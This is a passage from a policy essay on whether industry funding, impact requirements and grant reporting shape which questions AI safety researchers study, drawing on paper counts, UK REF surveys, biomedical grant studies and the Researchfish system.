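Medicine and finance are also poor evidence that companies avoid some topics. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety and reliability research, and many of the rest presumably apply AI to those fields. Universities often have medical schools and hospitals, so they would write more medical papers than companies even if companies weren't avoiding the subject.

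Misinformation is a better candidate for a topic that companies avoid. The two groups differ little in how much they study persuasion, flattery and addiction, a subject that could embarrass a chatbot company. It is more striking that both published so little on it, with 22 papers in more than five years, none about addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

These counts have other weaknesses. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, so they would miss any persuasion tests described there. They probably undercounted Meta's work. Their keywords would also miss papers that describe a risk in unusual terms. The numbers for some topics are tiny. The data stop in March 2025, so they don't cover the recent growth in experiments on emotional reliance and flattery.

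More importantly, Strauss and colleagues compared papers by the researchers' employer rather than by funder. They counted a university paper that OpenAI paid for as a university paper, so if company money had redirected academics, it would have made university and company papers look more alike.

### Following the money

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded each one. Large technology companies had funded about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none.

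Researchers tend to build on work they cite, so if company-funded papers are cited more often, the companies' choice of topics can spread to researchers who have never taken their money. Any citation advantage could come from companies picking strong researchers, or from their funding tools and datasets that many people have to cite.

The "greater insularity" of company-funded research mentioned in the paper's full title is small. The share of citations that company-funded papers gave to other company-funded papers was about two percentage points above the average across funding types. Papers with public or charitable funding, and papers with no funding, had a stronger tendency to cite papers from their own group.

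The differences in subject were also modest. Company-funded papers gave 77% of their citations to their ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded papers. Papers with public or charitable funding leaned more towards theory. The fields counted are as broad as linguistics or computer vision, so the figures couldn't reveal a shift from research on harm to users towards research on jailbreaks. The funding data come from acknowledgements, which leave out any funding that authors forget to mention, and the data end in 2022.

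*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author who worked for a company, as did more than a third of those published in 2024. Only about a tenth of the papers with a company author had no authors from elsewhere.

Bosten and Kleinberg count every such paper as a conflict of interest by definition, but say this doesn't mean anyone acted on it. They didn't compare topics, so the "one paper in three" figure measures how often companies have an opportunity to influence research. The figure also leaves out academics who take company money without a company job.

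Company money may even widen a researcher's choice of questions. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a paper on the same field's reliance on industry, cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby. They found that academics with industry funding published more and could take on more novel and interesting topics. Some safety experiments need more computing than a university department can afford, so they may not happen without company support.

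### Social media research

The closest parallel to AI is research on social media, where some of the same companies hold the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Authors had disclosed fewer than half of these ties.

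They then grouped the papers by shared references, which produced five topics. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which might reveal harm that the platforms cause. We would expect this pattern from industrial distraction. But the rate of ties was about average in research on mental health, where the companies also have a lot to lose, and in research on political behaviour and social networks.

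The real differences may be larger than the measured ones. The team could compare public records with CVs for academics who had edited these papers, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics. Some papers classed as independent therefore probably had undetected ties. If such errors were equally common in every topic, they would have made the topics look more alike than they are.

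Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed researchers' priorities or chose researchers whose priorities were already suitable. Just 10% of the authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of funding and collaboration with each company. This concentration suggests companies picked a small group and stayed with it, which makes selection plausible. But the group could also have slowly changed its interests to please a long-term partner.

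### Food, alcohol and drugs

Health researchers have studied industry funding for longer than AI researchers have. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed the research on how industry sponsorship affects research agendas. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of alcohol industry funding, cites their review as evidence that industry-funded research can move entire fields towards topics that serve commercial interests instead of public health. The 2018 review maps the existing studies and, like most scoping reviews, doesn't combine them into a single estimate, so it gives no figure to apply to AI.

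Fabbri and colleagues also studied projects sponsored by the food industry. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the projects concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food. These percentages would be more informative if compared with the same figures for publicly funded projects.

When companies influence which questions are studied, the process can look ordinary. Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, and a month later two universities announced research posts paid for by cannabis companies. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* lists among their topics the drug's medical potential, the genetics of growing it in cold climates and its possible role in the opioid crisis. These are all legitimate subjects, and a cannabis company would like to see progress on each.

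*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* describes earlier studies that did not find that industry ties skew academic agendas, and notes that they relied on interviews, surveys or case studies. Asking researchers is a weak test, since they may not notice what has influenced them. Under industrial selection, where companies fund researchers whose work already suits them, those researchers could truthfully answer that the money had changed nothing about their work.

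The strongest numbers concern results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared drug and medical device trials sponsored by the manufacturer with trials that had other sponsors. The review was done for Cochrane, an organisation known for systematic reviews of medical evidence. It combined 75 earlier studies, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*. The review found no clear difference in reported harms.

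Lundh and colleagues concluded that the usual checks on trial quality couldn't explain the bias. One likely explanation is that the companies asked easier questions. A 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. A company can run a flawless trial of whether its drug is better than nothing without testing whether it is better than a rival product.

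AI safety researchers also choose what to compare a new method with. A study that compares a new safety filter with no filter will probably make the filter look useful. Google DeepMind's researchers chose a harder comparison when they tested sparse autoencoders against a linear probe. A count of studies by topic would miss this difference because it would put both kinds of study under "safeguards against misuse".

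Newer evidence is consistent with the Cochrane review. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. Companies may be good at predicting which drugs will succeed, so bias need not explain all of this difference.

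Research on statins in animals is an exception. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that company-sponsored studies gave lower estimates of how well the drugs worked. The company-sponsored studies still reached conclusions favouring the drug more often, in 18 of 19 studies compared with 21 of 28 for the others, although that difference could be due to chance.

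One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs accurate results from animal studies, while a company trying to persuade doctors needs favourable ones. If so, the purpose of AI safety research may matter as much as who pays for it. Anthropic had good reason to want the truth when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, but a study aimed mainly at regulators or customers deserves more suspicion.

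### The price of a new topic

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has estimated how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. To infer how much money makes up for a given change of direction, Myers looked at the amount on offer, how similar each topic was to a scientist's earlier papers, and whether the scientist applied.

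It takes a lot of money to get scientists to change what they study. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) reports that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for changing their research by 30%, a common size of change in the data. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a small change at an extra $1 million a year, a four-fold increase in funds. According to the American Economic Association's summary, scientists respond much more to a funding call when it is close to what they already do.

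Myers also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the funder's topic. Both effects faded after four or five years.

Targeted funding can still be worth the cost. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that more productive scientists pursue these grants, which may more than offset the extra expense.

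If these estimates carry over to AI, most company programmes are far too small to redirect an established researcher. An OpenAI safety fellowship is worth up to about $150,000, and the AI Safety Fund's largest grants were $600,000. Such programmes would mainly attract people whose work is already close to the company's priorities. That would be industrial selection, and it would happen even if the company did not want to influence anyone.

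AI researchers would probably change topics for less money than biomedical scientists would. A biomedical scientist may have spent decades on one disease and may own equipment that is useless for studying any other. An AI researcher can often apply the same skills and rented computing to a new problem, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction within about a year. Early-career fellows have even less to give up. A few months' pay and the prospect of a job might determine which specialty they enter, but Myers's data cover grants to people with existing laboratories and so offer little evidence about this.

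### Do companies just study what they know best?

A more innocent explanation for the pattern in AI papers is that companies and universities each study what they are good at, and money has little to do with it. On this view, companies study alignment and testing because they have the most capable models, the computing power to train them and staff who know how they work. Universities study medicine and misinformation because they have doctors, lawyers and social scientists.

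Access to data explains the companies' emphasis on alignment quite well, but it explains their research on risks in everyday use less well. Companies also have the best data on those risks, so if access to data decided what people study, they should publish proportionately more than universities on how chatbots persuade or mislead users. According to Strauss and colleagues' counts, companies devote about the same share of their research to persuasion as universities do, and a much smaller share to misinformation.

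Researchers need more than data. A machine learning engineer with a million conversations may not know how to measure dependence, and privacy is a legitimate obstacle to publishing research on those conversations. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71% of them in academia, about what keeps them from doing research with human participants. Lack of time had the greatest effect, at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Career worries scored only 0.9.

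Of 17 researchers interviewed, one had to give up a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a purely computational paper at less than $1,000. Technical researchers also valued studies of people less than social scientists did, and some had advisers who discouraged such studies. The sample came mostly from one conference, and people may misjudge their own motives. Still, the interviews help explain why even university researchers have published so little on persuasion and addiction, which they can neglect without any encouragement from a company.

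Beliefs about risk also affect which questions are studied. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to what they consider a speculative idea, that future AI could cause a catastrophe. Many people who take that idea seriously would study alignment wherever they worked. If a company hires them for that reason, its papers will reflect both their convictions and its hiring.

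Counts of papers can't separate these explanations. Suppose a company's fellows publish 30 papers on overseeing AI agents and none on emotional dependence. The mentors may have talked some fellows out of studying dependence, the company may have rejected everyone who proposed it, nobody may have proposed it, or the company may have discouraged publication of a completed study. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. This would help distinguish a change of mind from selection but would miss unpublished studies.

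Which rules would help depends on whether researchers are steered toward certain questions or selected because they already want to study them. A promise to let grantees choose their own questions protects someone whom a mentor might otherwise steer. It does nothing about selection, because the people the company selected are already free to study what they like. To address selection, someone would have to look at everything the company funds, find the missing questions and pay other people to study them.

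## Do impact requirements change which questions are studied?

A company that lets researchers choose their topics can still influence the choice by supporting only people who can show that their work had an impact. AI developers' programmes are too new to tell how this affects a field. British universities have a longer record with impact requirements, because the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF) tied part of their public funding to impact.

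### How the REF scores impact

In each round of the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of experts judge a university's work in each subject on the quality of its research outputs, its impact and its research environment. The university argues for its impact in case studies, which UKRI (2023), the UK's public research funder, describes as five-page documents about an impact and the research behind it. Universities submitted 6,975 of them in 2014, according to UKRI's *REF impact*, and over 6,000 in 2021.

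Only effects outside academia count as impact, for instance on the economy, public policy, health or the environment. A theorem that reorganised a field would score nothing for impact if only other researchers used it, though the papers could do well as outputs. Preventing harm counts, so research that stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model would qualify in principle.

Impact made up 20% of the overall score in the UK's Research Excellence Framework in 2014 and 25% in 2021. The funding bodies use the results to share out about £2 billion a year. Manville, d'Angelo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Understanding perceptions of the Research Excellence Framework among UK researchers* that these bodies pay only for work in the top two grades, and that work graded 4* earns four times as much as work graded 3*. A case study that slips from 4* to 3* therefore loses three-quarters of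 the money it would have earned. Times Higher Education's *The impact of impact* noted that universities needed only about one case study for every ten academics in 2014, so each one had a large effect on the score.

The next round will work in much the same way. The REF 2029 (2025) guidance, which the REF team finalised in November 2026, keeps impact at 25%, with 55% for outputs and 20% for the research environment. Universities must submit by 24 November 2028, and the results will affect funding from the 2030–31 academic year. The science minister paused preparations in September 2025, but when they resumed that December, the funding bodies largely kept the 2021 method of assessing impact. Christopher Smith, the government's choice to run the funding body Research England, told MPs he expected a simpler formula for turning scores into money, according to Times Higher Education's *Incoming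 Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link*.

The rules allow for long delays between research and impact. The impact must occur between August 2020 and July 2028, but the research can date from as far back as 2008. Under the impact guidance that REF 2029 (2025) published in December 2025, the research must also have made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without it the impact would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. If the panel isn't persuaded that it did, the case study gets no grade. How well panels can judge this depends on how accurate the case studies are.

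Under the same guidance, a department with 20 full-time researchers has to submit three case studies. If it also submits 50 papers, as it would at the 2021 rate, each paper is worth 1.1% of the department's score and each case study 8.3%, so one case study counts for as much as seven or eight papers. The head of department therefore has a strong reason to want three good case studies. But the university chooses its best examples and doesn't have to show that they represent the department's work, so most of the 20 could do research with no visible use without lowering the department's score. The REF therefore puts much less pressure on the average researcher than a grant that each person must justify by its impact.

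### What researchers report

In 2018 a pilot study surveyed 598 academics at Cardiff, Lincoln, Sheffield and Sussex. Times Higher Education's *REF* (2019) reported that 15.4% of them said they had been asked to change the focus of their research to suit the REF. Some of these requests may have carried a threat, since 17.5% of the sample said their department had indicated that their role could change if they didn't perform well enough.

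The survey didn't establish what the requests were about. James Wilsdon, who co-wrote the study, thought managers were probably pressing people to aim for higher-impact journals rather than to change the direction of their work. If so, 15.4% overstates how many faced pressure over their topic, though aiming for a particular journal can also influence what people study. The figure also doesn't show how many people complied.

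Manville and colleagues followed this with a national survey in late 2020 and early 2021, which drew 2,934 responses. Respondents rated the REF's influence on their own research and on their research community, from −3 (greatly decreased) to +3 (greatly increased). "Authenticity" meant how far research reflects researchers' own intellectual interests.

| Average rating of the REF's influence | Own research | Research community |
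| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Authenticity | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Public relevance | +0.30 | +0.54 |
| Number of outputs | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Quality of outputs | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Game playing | Not asked | +1.95 |

Most respondents thought the REF had made their community's research more relevant to the public and less novel. Asked about their own work, they most often said the REF had made no difference, according to Times Higher Education, but those who said it had made their work less novel outnumbered those who said more novel.

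People may not notice how their own choices have changed, in which case the second column is closer to the truth. Or they may be repeating rumours about their colleagues. In their focus groups, Manville and colleagues found many misconceptions about what the REF allows. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Game playing has the highest rating in the table, and over 85% of respondents thought the REF had increased it. Their examples included hiring people with high-scoring papers shortly before the deadline and telling a good story in a case study. Both can raise a university's score without changing what its researchers study.

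The sample underrepresented research-intensive universities, which receive most of the money, and people with strong feelings about the REF were probably more likely to respond. Research England, which manages the REF, commissioned the study, but the results do not reflect well on it.

Computer science, the subject closest to AI safety, is grouped with the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics. Manville and colleagues report that researchers in this group rated the REF's effect on the novelty of their own work at +0.26 on average, meaning more novel. This looks like a misprint for −0.26, because with +0.26 the averages for the four subject groups don't fit the overall figure of −0.48. The same researchers rated the effect on the novelty of their community's work at −0.57, the least negative rating of the four groups.

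### Separating impact from papers

Manville and colleagues asked about the REF as a whole, which scores papers as well as impact. The increase in public relevance probably comes mostly from the impact score, since a paper can get a high grade for originality and rigour without being useful to the public. It is harder to tell which part of the REF caused the loss of novelty.

Academics in the focus groups criticised both the way the REF scores papers and its impact element. On scoring, some described constant pressure to produce outputs, which left no time for ambitious long-term work, and a reluctance to publish in less prestigious journals. Others said that the impact element favoured applied research, because only some kinds of research have effects that can be measured within a few years. Some also valued the impact element because it rewarded useful work that their universities had previously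 overlooked and encouraged them to plan early for how people might use their findings.

Differences between subjects provide a rough check on whether scoring impact or scoring papers was the main cause of the lost novelty. The loss should be greatest in subjects where researchers felt the most pressure to be relevant if the main cause was scoring impact, and in those where they felt the most pressure to publish if it was scoring papers.

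| Subject group | Number of outputs | Public relevance | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical sciences, engineering and mathematics | +0.66 | +0.41 | −0.57 |
| Medicine, health and life sciences | +0.66 | +0.66 | −0.73 |
| Social sciences | +1.12 | +0.51 | −0.90 |
| Arts and humanities | +1.10 | +0.86 | −0.94 |

These are ratings of the research community. The two groups that reported the largest increases in output also reported the largest losses of novelty. Increases in public relevance match the losses less closely, because social scientists reported a smaller increase than medical researchers but a larger loss of novelty. This suggests that the increase in papers is the main cause of the lost novelty, but four groups are far too few to settle it, and the arts and humanities have high ratings on every measure.

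*Throwing Out the Baby with the Bathwater* (2015) argues that earlier national assessments, which scored papers but not impact, already had undesirable effects on research. Some of the lost novelty would therefore probably have been lost even if the REF had never scored impact.

British academics faced another impact requirement at the same time. RAND's *REF 2014 Impact Submissions* (2015) explains that the research councils, which award project grants, required researchers to describe how they would bring about impact in future. This requirement applied to each applicant, whereas the REF assesses past impact and mainly affects a university's income. An academic who says that "the impact agenda" has changed their work could mean either requirement or both.

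Grove (2017), in *The effects of funding policies on academic research*, interviewed academics from a range of disciplines and universities and found that the REF and the impact agenda pulled their research in competing directions and required different activities and skills. For example, a criminologist who spends a year helping a police force apply a finding has less time to write for a leading journal. Impact requirements may therefore partly offset the pressure to publish.

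The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reached a compatible conclusion in 2026, finding that the criteria for assessing research influence what kind of research people do. It mainly criticised heavy reliance on simple measures such as publication counts and citation rates, because they undervalue work that is useful to society and high-risk research, which has few suitable indicators. If the OECD is right, adding an impact score should help useful research but do little for a risky idea that may take 15 years to work.

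The OECD also warned that there is less evidence on whether newer assessment methods work, and suggested that governments pay for trials of them. Its brief summarises other research and gives policy advice, but doesn't estimate how many researchers changed topic because of any particular requirement.

### Evidence from the research itself

A better test would compare what people studied before and after a country began to score impact, using another country as a control. One such comparison, in economics and business, matched British universities with artificial counterparts built from data on American ones. It showed no sign that the 2014 REF had pushed researchers from economics towards business topics, a shift some people had feared. This is only modestly reassuring, because an economist could move from pure theory to advising on the minimum wage and still count as an economist, and because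 the comparison covers the whole of the 2014 REF, not just the impact score.

The case studies provide little evidence about whether researchers changed topics. Digital Science examined the research cited in the 2014 case studies. Of the references with a digital identifier, 42% were also outputs that universities had submitted to the REF or its predecessors. These outputs were spread evenly by publication date from 1996 to 2013, so only about a third would date from 2008 or later. Researchers had chosen many of these questions long before anyone scored impact, so the case studies mostly show that British research was already having an impact.

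The 2021 case studies could be more informative, since their authors had more time to respond to impact requirements. But universities pick their best examples, so even a large shift towards a topic such as health policy could mean only that universities had learned which case studies score well.

The evidence of changes in management is firmer. RAND's evaluation of the 2014 submissions found that universities had adopted new strategies for achieving and documenting impact. The change was more visible among the staff who organised the submissions than among academics. Some academics worried that the REF would favour applied research over basic research, but the evaluators thought it was unclear what the right balance was or whether universities had reached it.

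Scoring impact could also change which questions people study without any researcher changing direction. Suppose two departments do equally good science, but one works on crop diseases and the other on the origin of galaxies. The first can easily find impact case studies, so it earns more money and hires more people. After several rounds the country has more plant scientists and fewer astronomers. This resembles industrial selection, except that the funder is the state. In a post for BERA, the British Educational Research Association, Pinar and Unlu argue that the increased weight for impact may harm research in some science and engineering subjects and widen the gaps between subjects and universities. They were predicting where the money would go, and their post doesn't show that the questions have changed.

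### Long and short grants in biomedicine

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and recommended that Capecchi drop it. The NIH awarded the grant anyway, and Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project. By 1984 it was working, and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice. In 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the resulting techniques.

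Capecchi later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't produced strong results in time. We don't hear about the scientists who took the same risk and failed, or those who followed the reviewers' advice. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) looked for the general pattern by comparing two ways of funding leading biomedical scientists.

| | Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Typical NIH project grant |
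| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| What it funds | A person, who can change projects | A project with defined deliverables |
| First review | Lenient about early failure | Unforgiving of failure |
| Evidence for renewal | Five best papers and a short proposal | A long list of accomplishments |
| If support ends | Two more years of funding to wind down | No comparable period |

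The comparison rests on Manso's theory. A researcher can either exploit a method that works or explore one that may not. If an early failure ends the funding, exploring is too risky. If nothing depends on results, the researcher may not try hard enough. The best arrangement tolerates early failure, rewards long-run success and gives frequent advice. The Hughes institute's programme comes close to this, and its second review depends much more on performance than the first. Azoulay said in an interview that the aim is to reward "future performance, not performance today" (reposted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time*, 2009).

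Azoulay and colleagues tracked the work of 73 scientists through 2006, all of whom the institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because the institute picks people who are already stars, the team compared them with NIH-funded scientists from the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used each scientist's record to estimate the probability that the institute would have appointed them, and weighted the prizewinners so that as a group they resembled the appointees.

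They then compared changes over time. If the appointees' output of highly cited papers had doubled while the prizewinners' rose by half, for example, the institute's estimated effect would be only the extra growth, about a third. This removes the effect of any fixed difference in talent between the groups.

The programme increased the number of papers by an estimated 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The appointees also took up newer subjects. The keywords on their papers were more novel than those of the prizewinners and more likely to change after the appointment, and a wider range of journals cited the work. They also produced more flops, with 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment, after adjusting for age.

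The extra flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than Azoulay and colleagues suggest. If total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, although this calculation is rough because the two estimates are separate. The share in the top 1% rose by about 40%, which could come from bolder research or just better-funded research. The change in keywords is better evidence that the scientists explored more.

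The institute didn't assign its awards at random, so its selectors may have spotted people who were about to do their best work. The awards could also bring more money, higher status, useful colleagues and stronger trainees, and status alone can attract citations. Azoulay and colleagues discuss these explanations but can't rule them all out. They also can't say which feature mattered most, because the institute offered long funding, leniency, freedom and advice together.

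Reviewers of the NIH grants in this comparison wanted scientific results, rather than the changes outside science that the REF counts as impact. The study is therefore evidence about the effects of early judgement and fixed deliverables. An impact requirement can impose both on every grant, or avoid both, as the REF does when it accepts 20-year-old research.

### Where AI safety differs

AI safety grants typically last between a few months and two years, which is shorter than the grants that Azoulay and colleagues called short. The biomedical results may not apply directly, because AI experiments are often much faster than experiments on mice. A grant is long enough if a researcher can try a risky idea, see it fail and try another before the funder decides on renewal. That might take three months for someone testing a new monitor on current models, but years for a mathematician trying to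 prove a theorem.

The case for patience also depends on how much time is left before dangerous systems arrive. The Hughes institute's appointees had more than a decade to produce their best papers. A safety researcher who expects dangerous systems within five years could reasonably prefer a modest improvement within a year to a small chance of a breakthrough in the late 2030s.

A more troubling difference is that an AI developer may be both the funder and the main user of the results. REF panels judge impact on anyone outside academia, so if a study leads a regulator to restrict a product, the university can claim that as impact even if the manufacturer objects. If an AI developer instead defines impact as an improvement to its own models, researchers get credit for helping it fix a jailbreak but not for persuading a regulator to delay a model. Applicants who understand this will tend to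 propose problems that the company already wants to solve.

One advantage of having the user close at hand is quick feedback. An engineer at the company can tell a researcher within days that a monitor is too slow to deploy, whereas a British academic may wait years to learn whether a ministry used a report. Azoulay and colleagues think frequent advice is one of the things that help people explore. A company could provide that advice without letting the engineer's opinion decide whether the researcher gets another grant.

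Many AI safety researchers want their work to have impact even when no one requires it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, changed course without a funder telling it to. For researchers like these, a requirement mainly changes which kind of impact they pursue. Suppose a researcher can either build a monitor that a company might adopt in six months or study whether such monitors will stop working as models become more capable. The study might prevent a disaster by discouraging companies from relying on a weak safeguard, but there would be little evidence afterwards that it had. A researcher who has to demonstrate impact has good reason to build the monitor, especially a newcomer who notices which projects lead to jobs.

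A funder could copy the parts of the REF that are easiest on researchers by assessing its portfolio as a whole, waiting several years and accepting that most projects will have no impact to report. If each of The Alignment Project's 60 projects counted as one full-time researcher, the REF 2029 scale would require only five case studies in total. This would also cost less. The 2014 REF cost an estimated £246 million, and the OECD recommends assessing research only when the assessment has a clear purpose and the effort is proportionate. Even two weeks of documenting impact would take up about a tenth of an OpenAI fellow's five-month term.

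Dropping impact requirements might not make safety research bolder, though. The British evidence gives at least as much reason to blame the pressure to publish for researchers' caution. OpenAI's fellowship requires an output by the end of the term, and that deadline may lead a fellow to abandon a risky idea even if nobody asks about impact.

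## Do reports to funders show whether research had an effect?

By February 2027 OpenAI will know whether each of its safety fellows has delivered a paper. Finding out whether anyone used the papers would take longer, and OpenAI would have to keep asking once the fellows had left. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, already does this on a large scale, and for more than ten years has used an online system called Researchfish to ask grant holders what came of their research.

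### What grant holders have to report

The lead researcher on a UKRI grant or fellowship must submit a report every year, from early in the project until at least five years after it ends, according to UKRI's *Reporting your project's outcomes*. The reports cover publications, collaborations, further funding, public engagement, intellectual property and other results, according to Dementia Researcher's *Researchfish Closure*. Someone with a three-year grant will therefore file about eight reports, most of them after the funding ends. A researcher who expects no further results can ask UKRI to close the record.

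Researchers who miss the reporting deadline can't lead or co-lead a new project for any of UKRI's research councils until they submit the overdue report. Under the same sanctions policy, UKRI withholds payments on the award the report covers if that award is still running. Other funders have similar rules. Cancer Research UK's *Reporting research outputs* sets a shorter reporting period, three years after the award ends, and Imperial College London warns its staff that the charity will withhold payments from the institution if a report is missing.

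These penalties are for not reporting. A researcher who truthfully reports that nothing came of a project has met UKRI's requirements, so this is less demanding than having to demonstrate impact. It also gives researchers less reason to exaggerate, though they may still want to look good, since UKRI publishes most of the information. UKRI largely relies on researchers to be honest. By submitting a report, they confirm that it is truthful, accurate and as complete as practicable, and UKRI can penalise them later if it has concerns.

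### What UKRI does with the data

UKRI (2024) says in a notice to possible suppliers that it uses the data to communicate the value of its funding, learn what does and doesn't work, and monitor progress. It also has to report figures to its ministry, such as the number of jobs, new companies, papers and patents. For 2025 it planned to require reports on 27,000 awards, held by 17,000 researchers and worth £20 billion, and to invite reports on another 25,000 awards.

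Counting papers and companies helps with the first and third uses, but much less with the second. If 70% of long grants and 50% of short ones led to a patent, UKRI wouldn't know whether grant length caused the difference, because it may have given the long grants to stronger teams. Azoulay and colleagues had to build a matched group of scientists to study that question.

Wellcome, a large medical research charity, adopted Researchfish in 2019. It said it would use the data only to look at overall patterns, and not to assess the impact of individual grants or decide on applications, according to Cambridge Network, a business network that carried the announcement.

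### The end of Researchfish

Many academics disliked Researchfish. In the UK's *Government response to the Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy* (2024), the science secretary wrote that researchers complained of collecting much information that nobody referred to again. The government found that Researchfish "can be burdensome for users" and asked UKRI to consider all alternatives, including dropping it. It wanted funders to reuse existing data and to get more of the rest from research organisations rather than researchers.

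UKRI renewed its contract for Researchfish in July 2025 after a competitive tender. UKRI's *Update on research outcomes collection service* promised better questions and less retyping. Wellcome stopped using Researchfish after the reporting round that ended in March 2026 and now takes final reports on its own platform. In January 2026 Elsevier, the publisher that owns Researchfish, confirmed that it would close the system on 31 July 2027 (Times Higher Education, *Impact tracking tool Researchfish to be closed down next year*, 2026). Elsevier will delete each funder's data within a year of the closure.

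Researchers will still have to report after the software is gone. UKRI and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds health research in England, both plan another reporting round in early 2027. According to Times Higher Education, Rob Johnson, who runs a research consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that AI might track results without manual form-filling, but that the reporting burden could get worse if each funder had its own replacement for the software.

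In *After Researchfish*, Harrison and Demes propose compiling the reports from open publication records. A researcher who deposits a paper in Europe PMC, a free library of biomedical research, links it to the grant that paid for it. The link passes to OpenAlex, an open database with over 16 million award records from about 30,000 funders. More than half of these awards are linked to at least one output. The funder then downloads the list of linked outputs and contacts only the researchers whose entries are missing. Harrison works for Europe PMC and Demes for OpenAlex, so they are recommending their own services, but the method would save researchers from typing the same titles every year.

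Funders would learn less about impact if they stopped asking questions once the list of papers became automatic. Harrison and Demes want open records to cover outputs such as papers, datasets, software and clinical trials, and would leave unpublished or sensitive results to the funders' own systems. If an AI developer reads a paper and delays a model because of it, no publication database will record the delay. A funder that relied only on the automatic list would have almost no record of such effects, even if its record of outputs were very complete.

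### Long delays and unverified claims

Even a detailed report can come too early to show all of the research's effects. *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (Stevenson, Grant and colleagues, 2023) found that, on average, about ten years passed from the start of the research to the end of its impact. The average was three years longer in medicine, science and engineering than in the social sciences and humanities. Eight years of reports on a three-year grant would therefore often miss the later effects, although some AI safety research could have an effect much sooner.

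Researchers also don't know all the ways their work is used. An engineer who reads a paper and changes a safety filter has no particular reason to tell the author. Self-reports can therefore understate the effect of research as well as overstate it.

The REF requires stronger evidence than Researchfish does, because universities must also list sources that corroborate each impact. *Beyond Academia* (Terämä, Smallman and colleagues, 2016) reports that a pilot exercise found universities had few systems for collecting evidence of impact and relied heavily on what senior academics personally knew. After the 2014 round, a large majority of panel members told evaluators that the process had let them judge impact fairly and reliably, although they were evaluating a process they had carried out themselves.

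Terämä and colleagues used software to group 6,637 case studies from 2014 by their wording. They found six broad kinds of impact, including clinical uses, policy, enterprise and public engagement. They saw no sign that the panels rewarded one kind more than another. Departments that scored high for impact also tended to score high for their papers. Terämä and colleagues take this to suggest that universities weren't achieving impact at the expense of good research, but a strong university may be better at both research and writing case studies.

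About 34% of the 2021 case studies mentioned a sum of money or a return on investment, but Stevenson and colleagues found that universities expressed these in too many ways to combine them meaningfully. They also found no single route from research to impact, and thought it would be difficult to design a balanced set of measures.

Both teams analysed what universities had written. They didn't ask hospitals, ministries or companies whether the claimed changes had happened, or what would have happened without the research. The case studies are therefore good evidence that research can be useful in many ways, but weak evidence of how much difference it made.

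### One monitor and three funders

Suppose three groups are independently trying to build a monitor that catches AI agents stealing passwords. An AI developer funds the first group, a charity the second and a government the third. The first group finishes, and the developer installs its monitor. It prevents 10 thefts a month for two years, or 240 in all, until something better replaces it. Without the first group, the other two would each have finished an equally good monitor three months later.

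Under full counting, each of the three funders that supported work on the technique claims all 240 thefts, so their annual reports add up to 720, three times the real number. Under shared counting, the funders divide the 240, most simply into 80 each.

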